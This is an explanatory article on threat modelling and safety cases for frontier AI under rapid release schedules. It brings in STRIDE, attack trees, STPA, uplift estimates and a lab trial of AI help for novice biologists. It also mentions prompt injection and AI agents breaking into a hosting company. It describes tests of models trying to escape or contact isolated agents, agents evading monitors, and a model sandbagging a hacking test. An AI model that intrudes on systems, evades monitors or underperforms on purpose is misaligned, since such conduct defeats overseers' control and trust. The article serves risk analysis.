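# Threat modelling in fast AI development and release cycles

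## What is threat modelling, and why is it hard to fit into AI release schedules?

Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance how a system could suffer or cause harm, and deciding what to do about it. Software engineers developed it to find weaknesses in a design before attackers found them in the finished product. The companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time) now also use it to work out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. The resulting document, called a threat model, sets out who or what could cause a given harm, by which steps, and where the AI system changes the likelihood of that harm.

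Threat modelling developed in engineering, where a design usually stays the same long enough for people to study it. Frontier AI models change more often. OpenAI, for example, released new language models on five separate dates between early September and mid-November 2026. A developer that wants to analyse each new model has to decide what the analysis will cover, when to do it, and how much of the previous analysis is now out of date.

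### The four questions

The best-known early method, STRIDE, dates from 1999. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it, and Microsoft popularised it through a 2004 book, as Infosecurity Magazine recounts. The name abbreviates six things an attacker might do: spoof an identity, tamper with data, repudiate an action (deny having done it), disclose information, deny service to others, or elevate their own privileges. For each part of a design, an engineer asks whether an attacker could do any of the six.

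Most current practice uses lists of this kind to help answer four questions. The security consultant Adam Shostack explains the logic of these questions in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). Suppose a company is building a payment service for shops. *What are we working on?* The engineers draw the shop's till, the server, the database and the connections between them. *What can go wrong?* They search the drawing for threats. A typical one, from Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, is that anyone can connect to the service and run commands without proving who they are. *What are we going to do about it?* The team can require a key, remove the commands or accept the risk. *Did we do a good job?* One person tries to connect without a key, and another checks that the drawing still matches the product.

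The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by a group of practitioners, words the last question slightly differently in its section *What is threat modeling?*: did we do a good *enough* job? The word "enough" matters because no team lists every threat. Somebody has to decide when to stop looking, and a release date gives that person a reason to stop early.

Threat modelling can be repeated as a system changes. The Manifesto says it should find design flaws at the start of a system's life and throughout it. *Getting Started*, a guide by the Norwegian energy company Equinor for its own programmers, recommends doing it "early and often". That advice is easy to follow in ordinary software, because a small change to the product usually requires only a small change to its diagram.

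Threat modelling is harder for language models because STRIDE assumes software that behaves the same way every time. A language model is probabilistic, so an attack that failed in testing may succeed on a later try. Infosecurity Magazine compares two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form, and engineers have a known fix that makes the database treat the input as data. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. The model follows them using the same ability that makes it useful, and the magazine thinks a complete fix is unlikely. Developers can instead offer a statistical assurance with a wide margin of uncertainty, which makes the question "did we do a good job?" much harder to answer.

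The first question, "what are we working on?", is also hard to answer for a language model, because a diagram can't show what the model can do the way it can for the payment service. The developer trains the model and then finds out what it can do, partly through dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that a threat model treats as hazardous. Much of the answer therefore arrives only after the model exists, when people are already waiting to release it.

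### Protecting the model, and protecting others from it

An AI developer uses threat modelling in two different ways. In the older one, the AI system is the target, and the developer asks who might steal customers' data, sabotage a training run or copy the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model.

In the newer use, the AI system is the means or the source of the harm. The simpler case is misuse, in which a person who intends harm uses the model for skill or labour. In the other case, which developers usually call loss of control, the model takes harmful actions that no one authorised. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covers both the older and newer uses. It compares the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies, which are their published policies on evaluations,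 safeguards and who makes decisions. Eleven of the twelve frameworks covered the security of model weights. The most common threat models of the newer kind were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

Coverage beyond those was uneven. Meta's policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's added harmful manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. xAI and Naver explicitly named loss of control. Automated AI research is hard to place on such a list because faster research is not in itself a harm. The danger is that it would leave everyone less time to analyse the other risks.

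The two uses overlap in practice. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the developer's monitoring and access limits, so a weakness in security undoes the work on misuse. More recently, developers have also begun to treat the model itself as a possible attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the resulting tests, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the live internet, break through security boundaries, or contact agents that OpenAI means to keep separate from them.

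When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, the duties included building threat models, running capability evaluations and setting thresholds. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the results feed directly into decisions about whether and how to release a model. People outside the developer are in a worse position to do this work. Shostack, in an academic paper on threat modelling and power, observes that people who did not create a system have different information, skills and choices available to them from those who did. OpenAI has narrowed that gap somewhat. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company agreed in November 2026 to give four independent evaluators access to unfinished models, source code and training data, as each evaluation requires.

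### The life of a model

In pretraining, the developer trains a frontier model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and the model picks up language, facts and considerable skill. The developer then trains it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as writing a program or solving a problem, the developer's software scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Much of a model's ability to work through a long task by itself comes from this second stage.

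The UK government's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices for managing them. This departs from the earlier view that a model could hurt nobody until outsiders could use it, which gave developers some reason to treat development as a private matter. OpenAI has reached a similar position and says it should train frontier models without live internet access. It relies on isolation at this stage because it does not yet trust alignment, the degree to which a model does what its developers intend.

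Developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which they must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) names two. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open unprecedented ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, safeguards for a High model must be adequate before deployment, while those for a Critical model must be adequate during development, regardless of release plans. A threat model that places an ability at the Critical level can therefore delay training as well as release.

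OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also proposes making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI. It doubts that it can yet match those industries' rigour, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

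The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model. The model now has real tools and real work, even though this stage can look like a rehearsal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed, while staff were trying it out, in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring access to a limited group.

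External release follows, and it can be staged, meaning that the developer widens access to a model in steps, with a check before each one. Developers can also give groups of users different access depending on how much they trust them. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), Anthropic released a single underlying model under two names on 9 November 2026. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone but blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology, which an older model answers instead. Mythos 5.2 lacks those blocks and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

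No set of safeguards removes all risk. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and releasing a model means accepting it. Outsiders have difficulty judging how large it is. For example, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. This helps biologists whose harmless questions used to be blocked, but the figure alone does not show whether dangerous requests now get through more often.

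Threat models have to be revisited when a model is updated. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for risk assessment after deployment, drawing on monitoring and on investigations of serious incidents. Even a drop in cost can be a reason to reassess. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new Astra beats its predecessor by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Attackers benefit from lower costs too, so a threat model that had dismissed some attack as too expensive needs another look.

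### How fast the models come

The table gives OpenAI's main releases since August 2025.

| Model | Release | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Start of the GPT-5 series |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Followed an urgent internal push to answer Google's Gemini 3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Last GPT-5 version before GPT-6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Eight weeks after GPT-5.6 |
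| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Eight days after Anthropic's Fable 5.2 |

The dates from July to September come from OpenAI's list of releases, and the last one comes from a Romanian news report, *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). The table leaves out intermediate versions such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, as well as the smaller models: GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. GPT-6.1 Astra is missing because OpenAI held it back on safety grounds.

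Competition affects these dates. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused less central projects to strengthen the company's models after Gemini 3 appeared. The eight-day gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker evidence of competitive pressure. Nobody trains a frontier model in eight days, so at most OpenAI could have timed its release in response to Anthropic's.

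Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models across the field with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI finds that the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Those figures run to June 2026.

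The seven-week figure measures how soon another model, from any company, overtakes the leader, not how much time is available for safety analysis. Developers prepare several models in parallel, and when a model takes months to train, they can study it during those months. But a developer that stops for seven weeks at the end of the process may release a model that is no longer the best.

The steps between successive leading models are also small. Epoch AI puts the rise in the top score at 14 points a year since September 2024, or roughly two points every seven weeks, while the 90% confidence interval for o1's score alone spans nearly three points. But a general score can stay almost level while one hazardous skill jumps, so a small rise doesn't show that a developer can safely reuse most of its last threat model. Tests of a single skill can also disagree. Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more software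 vulnerabilities than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on one of the company's internal tests, but Mediasat notes that the two models were roughly level on the company's other evaluations.

### Risk, rework and lead time

People arguing about whether threat modelling is worth the time tend to mix up three questions: whether it reduces catastrophic risk, whether it reduces rework, and whether it shortens lead time. Rework is work redone because a problem emerged after the stage when the team could have handled it. Lead time is the time from starting a piece of work to releasing it.

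The oldest argument for threat modelling is that it reduces rework. Shostack, a consultant whose firm teaches the method, uses the proverb "measure twice and cut once". The argument is plausible, but OpenAI's trouble with its long-running model shows how hard it is to test. The company had to build evaluations and monitoring after staff had started using the model, which looks like rework. Yet OpenAI describes the failures as novel and credits gradual deployment with exposing them. If earlier analysis could not have predicted the failures, OpenAI could not have handled them sooner.

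Threat modelling can reduce rework and still delay releases. Suppose the analysis takes three weeks per model and, once in every four models, prevents a six-week repair. Over four models, the developer spends twelve weeks to save six, so each model is released a week and a half later on average. If the same analysis takes one week, the developer spends four weeks to save six, a net saving of two weeks. If it runs alongside training and delays no other work, it may add no calendar time, though it takes just as many hours of work. Whether threat modelling speeds up releases depends on how long the analysis takes, how often it finds something, how long the late repair would have taken, and whether other work has to wait for the analysis.

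Catastrophic risk can move independently of both. A developer that cuts its training cluster off from the internet may prevent a disaster that would otherwise have happened in one year out of a hundred. In the other ninety-nine, it has spent the time and cannot point to any repair it avoided. A team can also become very good at catching easily fixed faults early, and release sooner as a result, without ever examining the one route that leads to mass harm. On 18 November 2026, the day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI wrote that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases" and give it greater confidence to go ahead. OpenAI is claiming that the requirements lower risk and lengthen lead time, but this is a developer's account of its own policy, with no comparison group.

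The three questions call for different evidence. A company can count late repairs and weeks to release for each model, and compare teams that work differently, but it cannot count the catastrophes that its analysis prevented. Most people would expect years to pass without a catastrophe whether or not the analysis worked. A study that finds fewer late fixes among software teams is evidence about rework, but very weak evidence about whether a threat model would stop a pandemic.

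## How is a threat model for a catastrophic AI failure built?

Since nobody can count the catastrophes that an analysis prevents, AI developers have to reason about them step by step, using methods borrowed from two older fields. Security engineers study people who attack a system on purpose. Safety engineers practise hazard analysis, the study of how a system can do harm even when everyone involved means well. Each method leaves gaps when the system is a trained model that nobody can fully specify.

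### Methods for studying attackers

In a STRIDE analysis, engineers mark the trust boundaries on a diagram of the system, the places where data crosses from something they don't control to something they do. They then consider six kinds of threat at each boundary. If a developer's staff use an AI agent to write code, the engineers might check whether an outsider's message could pass for an instruction from staff (spoofing), someone could alter the training data (tampering), or the agent could delete a file without leaving a log (repudiation). They might also check whether the model's weights could leak (information disclosure), a flood of requests could stop the monitoring service (denial of service), or the agent could pick up a password that gives it more access than its task needs (elevation of privilege). They list each threat they find with a countermeasure.

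This works well for protecting the weights and the training run, but badly for misuse. Suppose a paying customer asks a model for help with a weapon and gets it. The customer used a real account, altered no data and gained no access beyond what the account allows. Every component on the drawing did what its engineers intended, and the harm happens outside the drawing. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) called attacks on the model "effect on model" and misuse of it "effect on world". MITRE, an American non-profit, already kept a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and the paper recommended building another for the ways people could use AI to attack others. It also pointed out that methods of this kind consider only adversaries. Neither catalogue would include a model that does damage without an attacker.

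An attack tree, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier described in 1999, starts with the attacker's goal at the top, such as copying a model's weights. Underneath, the analyst lists ways to reach it, such as bribing an employee, breaking into the storage servers, or tricking an AI agent into sending the files out. Each of these splits again. Some branches are alternatives, so any one is enough (an OR). Others are all required (an AND). For example, someone who breaks into the servers needs both a password and a way to get a very large file past the limits on outgoing traffic. If the analyst can estimate the probability of each of the lowest branches, they can calculate the probability of reaching the goal. For an AND, they multiply the probabilities. For an OR with two independent branches A and B, the formula is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), so two routes with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2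 give 0.28.

Safety engineers use closely related methods. A fault tree traces a failure back to its causes, and an event tree traces an initial event forward to its possible outcomes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the usual way to combine them, which is to use fault trees to find the chance that each protective system in an event tree fails.

These trees contain only the branches somebody thought of. An engineer can list most of the ways into a server, but a new model may have an ability nobody has tested, and the tree will have no branch for it. Trees also get large. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, decided against using attack trees to study AI-assisted cybercrime. They reasoned that a tree for one typical company network would hide how differently AI helps against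 other networks, that data on specific networks is scarce, and that experts might not be able to supply all the estimates a full tree needs.

### STPA and failures without an attacker

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, gives orders to a process and receives feedback about it. Things can go wrong even when no part has broken, because an order is mistaken, missing or late. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes the procedure. The analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. The analyst then diagrams who controls what, searches the diagram for unsafe control actions, and looks for what could cause each one.

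*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies these steps to a generic frontier developer whose engineers use a coding agent. One of the six losses it lists is people losing control of the company's own infrastructure or code. This could happen if the safeguards no longer match what the deployed model can do, which is a hazard. The corresponding requirement is that safeguards match the model's capabilities at all times, and that the developer strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model if a mismatch appears.

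Their control diagram has an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent, with the company's code at the bottom. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team orders a running agent to shut down, but too late. A complete description of such an action has five parts: who acts (the oversight team), what they do (order the shutdown), what is wrong with it (the timing), the circumstances (the agent has already produced something harmful) and the hazard it leads to. Carlucci and colleagues then give possible causes. The team may see the danger but need an approval that takes too long, or the warning may be waiting in a queue.

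No test of the model would reveal that queue, and the shutdown command itself may work perfectly. STPA is attractive for AI mainly because it can find hazards like this one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still produce a hazard. STPA also copes fairly well with the missing specification, because the analyst doesn't need to know how the agent reasons, only what it can change and how quickly. But that knowledge can be incomplete too, and the diagram will have no arrow to a system if nobody has noticed that the agent can reach it.

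The method has other weaknesses, most of which Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. Different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. The team worked from public documents, had a language model propose candidate causes, and has not confirmed that any of the problems it identified occurs in a real company. It also chose not to rank them, because outsiders lack the data to judge which are likely or severe. A developer with a few weeks before release would therefore get a long list and still have to decide which items deserve attention.

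One of their findings bears directly on fast releases. It comes from a companion technique, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which traces how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. When a company switches its staff to a new model, the agent's behaviour changes overnight but the monitoring keeps the settings that suited the old model, which leaves a gap even though nobody has made a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI also describe monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it ends, so a warning may arrive after a colleague has accepted the code. However, the technique assumes that every person and system involved is trying to do its job, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

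### From a harm to its safeguards

For catastrophic risks, developers mostly follow a sequence that borrows from all of these methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes this sequence in a series of reports on frontier safety frameworks. The Forum is reporting on its own members, so its account shows what companies say they do.

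The analyst first chooses a harm. The analyst can start from a disaster, such as the use of a biological weapon, and ask how AI might contribute, or start from something a model can do and ask what harm could result. The Forum recommends doing both. It reserves the frameworks for harms with four features: the model adds risk beyond existing tools such as search engines, the damage would be very large, there is a credible path to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible. "Very large" has no agreed definition, though the Forum mentions tens of billions of dollars, and Britain's National Risk Register also counts more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic.

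The Forum groups the common threats into three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes loss of control and automated AI research. Every member's framework covers at least two. Weapons and cyberattacks have a history to study, but the Forum says autonomous behaviour has no precedent and no established way to assess it.

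The analyst next specifies the actor, because a model that would greatly help an amateur might add nothing for a state laboratory. The Forum's examples pair known chemical weapons with people of low or moderate skill, and new biological weapons with highly skilled people. A loss-of-control scenario may have no such actor, in which case the analyst describes a source of failure instead, such as an AI agent with access to the code that monitors it.

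The analyst then breaks the path into steps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* defines a risk scenario as an ordered chain of events from a single hazard to a concrete harm, including each barrier that holds or fails. In a misuse scenario, the steps might be forming a workable plan, obtaining what it requires, carrying out the skilled work and causing the harm.

For each step, the analyst asks how much easier the model makes it than it would otherwise be for the actor. This difference is called uplift. Uplift matters most at the steps where people usually fail. Perfect help with a step that 20% of attempts already get through multiplies the overall chance of success by five, while perfect help with a step that 95% get through raises that chance by only about 5%.

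A capability threshold is the point at which a model's help becomes serious. Meta's framework gives the example of "PhD level proficiency in biology" in a scenario about biological weapons. The developer then chooses dangerous-capability evaluations that should reveal whether a model has reached the threshold. These evaluations can be unreliable, because a test that is easy to run on every model, such as a set of written questions, may only loosely resemble the real step in the scenario.

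If a model crosses the threshold, the developer chooses safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum sorts them into five groups: removing dangerous knowledge from the model, training it to refuse, detecting and stopping harmful use, controlling who gets access, and helping outsiders such as governments to defend themselves. The threat model should guide the choice. For instance, further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo refusal training. This weakness is severe if the actor has a copy of the weights, but smaller if they can reach the model only through the developer's website. Finally, the developer estimates the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it.

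The sequence is less settled than this description suggests. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues examined who controls what in the published frameworks, and found that the documents identify someone with the authority to widen a model's deployment but nobody with the authority to narrow it. Such a person may well exist inside the companies, but outsiders cannot check.

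### An invented example in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, and the steps are deliberately abstract. Suppose that fifty groups a year attempt some catastrophic act. Each group must complete four steps, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Each chance applies to groups that have completed the earlier steps, so the chance of completing all four is the product, 0.02. The expected number of successes is therefore 50 × 0.02 = 1 a year.

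Now a developer releases a model that doubles the chance of the second step from 0.2 to 0.4, which raises the expected number from 1 to 2. The developer then adds a safeguard that removes the model's help in 80% of attempts. The chance of the second step returns to 0.2 in those attempts and stays at 0.4 in the other 20%, so the expected number falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

Even when the expected number of attacks is 1, there may be none. If the groups succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 64% without the model, 87% with the unprotected model and 70% with the safeguard.

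Every figure in this calculation is a guess, so it's worth seeing what happens when one of them is wrong.

| What is different | No model | Model, no safeguard | Model with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| The safeguard works in 40% of attempts | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| The fourth step has a chance of 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The model also raises the third step from 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |
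| The model attracts fifty more groups | 1 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Groups that needed the model's help at step two have half the usual chance at step three | 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

An error in the estimate for the fourth step, where the model gives no help, changes every column by the same factor. The model still doubles the risk, and the safeguard still removes most of the increase. A developer could therefore badly misjudge how hard the act is and still compare two safeguards correctly, but it could not say whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

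The extra groups raise the estimate the most. The safeguard reduces the help each group receives, but not the number of groups that try. A threat model that fixes the number of attackers at fifty and studies only the steps would give an estimate of 1.2 when the true figure was 2.4.

The last row of the table concerns skill. A group that completes the second step only because a model helped may be less skilled than a group that managed alone, and so more likely to fail at later steps. Multiplying by the usual chances of success at those steps then overstates the danger. If the model also helps with the later steps, the same calculation can understate the danger.

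The developer must also decide what to compare the answer with. The total is 1.2 expected successes, of which the model contributes 0.2. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers disagree about which baseline to use. Measuring every model against a fixed historical level keeps the standard steady, but it can penalise a careful developer when competitors release with weaker safeguards. If each developer counts only what its model adds to the existing risk, the total can rise gradually, which the Forum calls "risk creep". In the invented example, five successive releases that each added 0.2 would raise the total from 1 to 2.

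### Quantifying real pathways

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that existing approaches to modelling catastrophic AI risk usually convey uncertainty through narrative or a set of scenarios, without explicit probabilities. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to quantify the risk. Its general method, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), follows the practice of other safety-critical industries. Analysts first build the scenario and then put numbers on it, asking experts for estimates where data is missing.

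Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine cybercrime scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For each one, the yearly loss is the product of four quantities:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The analysts calculate the chance of success from a chain of steps like the invented one. The steps, s₁ to sₙ, are the tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of what attackers do. The analysts multiply the terms P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B), where B is the AI system's score on a test of hacking skill. Each term is the chance that an attacker completes a step, given that they completed the previous one and have an AI system with that score.

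Including B is useful in a field that releases models every few weeks. The experts' answers link test scores to risk, so an analyst can in principle test a new model and get a new estimate without consulting the experts again. This stops working once models solve every task in the test, because the score can no longer rise even if the risk does.

Getting the answers the first time was slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists. Nine took part, and they covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each gave 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, discussed them with the others in a workshop and then estimated again. The team says a process like this takes weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, it had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five invented specialists.

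The human experts' estimates of probabilities stayed fairly close together, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 1. Their estimates of how many attackers there would be, how often they would strike and how much damage they would do varied far more, and the spread grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average didn't reliably give wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert estimated a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

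The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of the other quantities were as much as 70% lower, and because the formula multiplies all the quantities together, the differences compounded. For the one scenario that both groups estimated, their estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. There is no record of actual losses to show which group was closer.

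With the AI systems of October 2025, the modelled risk was higher than the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder very skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also suspect an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages. The largest increase was in phishing, which depends on deceiving people, but neither of the two tests behind the estimates measures that skill.

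Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They offer them as a way for experts to find out precisely where they disagree, and the figures are useful for that. A more important limitation for a release decision is that the models assume attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, on the grounds that determined people can currently get around safeguards. The researchers say they could add a factor for safeguards, but without it the results correspond to the unprotected model in the invented example and don't estimate residual risk.

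Loss of control is harder still to quantify. Carlucci and colleagues argue that every stage of the method fails for this risk: there is no accepted way to divide the path into measurable steps, no catastrophe has occurred from which to estimate a rate, and tests of whether a model tends to misbehave are too immature to supply the numbers. They therefore used STPA, which needs no probabilities. The break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks later gave analysts a real incident to study, but it fell far short of catastrophe, and they cannot learn much from one such incident about how often a catastrophe would follow.

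### A laboratory test of one assumption

Threat models for biological weapons usually assume that an AI model can help a beginner do work that once required training. Until 2026, the evidence for this came mainly from small studies and from written tests on which models outscored experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested the assumption in a randomised trial in a real laboratory.

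The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 worked with the internet alone, and 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests. Nobody taught them the techniques. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus that laboratories use as a research tool. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

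Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished all three tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the team tracked. The models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

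After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the second step in the invented example were such a task, the expected number of successes with the unprotected model would be about 1.4, with the same 95% interval. That range includes both the doubling assumed in the example and no effect at all.

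The interval is so wide because far fewer people succeeded than expected. In planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of estimates were too high, by about two to three times for the internet group and five to eight times for the AI group. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. However, growing cells, which experts had thought a beginner would struggle to learn without a teacher, proved easier than they had predicted. Threat models rely on this sort of expert judgement for most of their numbers.

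The result does not transfer directly to a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so an attack would be harder than the trial in these respects. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, since people will get better at using these tools and developers will build more specialised ones. The trial tested only beginners, so it does not show how much a model helps a trained biologist. One of the two funders was the AI developers' industry body, which had input into parts of the design but no authority over it.

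The work also took longer than the time between model releases. Participants got GPT-5 two weeks before the trial ended. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, OpenAI had replaced it, and several more models have followed. A developer that wants to use the trial in a current threat model has to guess how much the figure of 1.4 has changed since then.

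## How does a safety case turn the analysis into a release decision?

A threat model can give a developer a long list of estimates, several of them guesses, and a set of proposed safeguards, but somebody still has to decide whether to release the model. In a safety case, the developer states what must be true for the release to be acceptable and argues from evidence that it is.

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that a system was safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that the rules gave companies little reason to examine their systems thoroughly. With a safety case, the company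 had to explain why its particular system was safe enough, and reviewers assumed it was unsafe until the company convinced them otherwise.

This suits frontier AI, because nobody yet knows which design rules would make a model safe. But it depends heavily on the quality of the argument, since a developer has no rule to fall back on if the argument is bad.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. The top claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, defined as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The claim holds only within a stated scope, which includes who can use the model, which safeguards are running, and how much the model can change. The developer must write a new case if further training uses more than a tenth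 of the computing power of the original training, or if better prompting and tools improve the model by more than a year's expected progress.

The top claim rests on narrower claims that together imply it, for instance that the model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon. Those claims rest on evidence, such as test results and experts' reports. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claims. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and give as evidence that it failed nearly every task in a test of hacking skill. The developer then has to argue that a real attack would require the skills tested, and that the testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance.

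It's easy to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published template that did this for the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack.

A careful case also records what safety engineers call defeaters, which are doubts that would defeat a claim if true. In the hacking example, one defeater is the possibility that the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. The developer can investigate the doubt, weaken the claim, or leave the doubt open and count it towards the residual risk. The person deciding on the release can see the doubt whichever option the developer chooses.

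In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, someone independent reviews it, and it then goes to whoever makes the decision, such as the board or a regulator. They stress that the case must make a claim about an outcome, so it isn't enough for the developer to say that it followed best practice or its own frontier safety framework. The framework covers all of the developer's models, while a safety case covers one, and in it the developer has to explain why a model that stays below the framework's thresholds is safe enough.

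A developer that ran a thousand separate models for ten years without a catastrophe would have only 10,000 model-years of experience, far too few to show that the risk is below the threshold of one in ten million. It therefore has to argue that the risk is that low by reasoning through steps like those in a threat model.

### What a developer can argue

The simplest argument, usually called an inability argument, is that the model can't do the harmful thing even if someone wants it to. The developer sets a capability threshold, runs dangerous-capability evaluations and shows that the model is below the threshold. This argument doesn't depend on assumptions about filters, users or the model's intentions.

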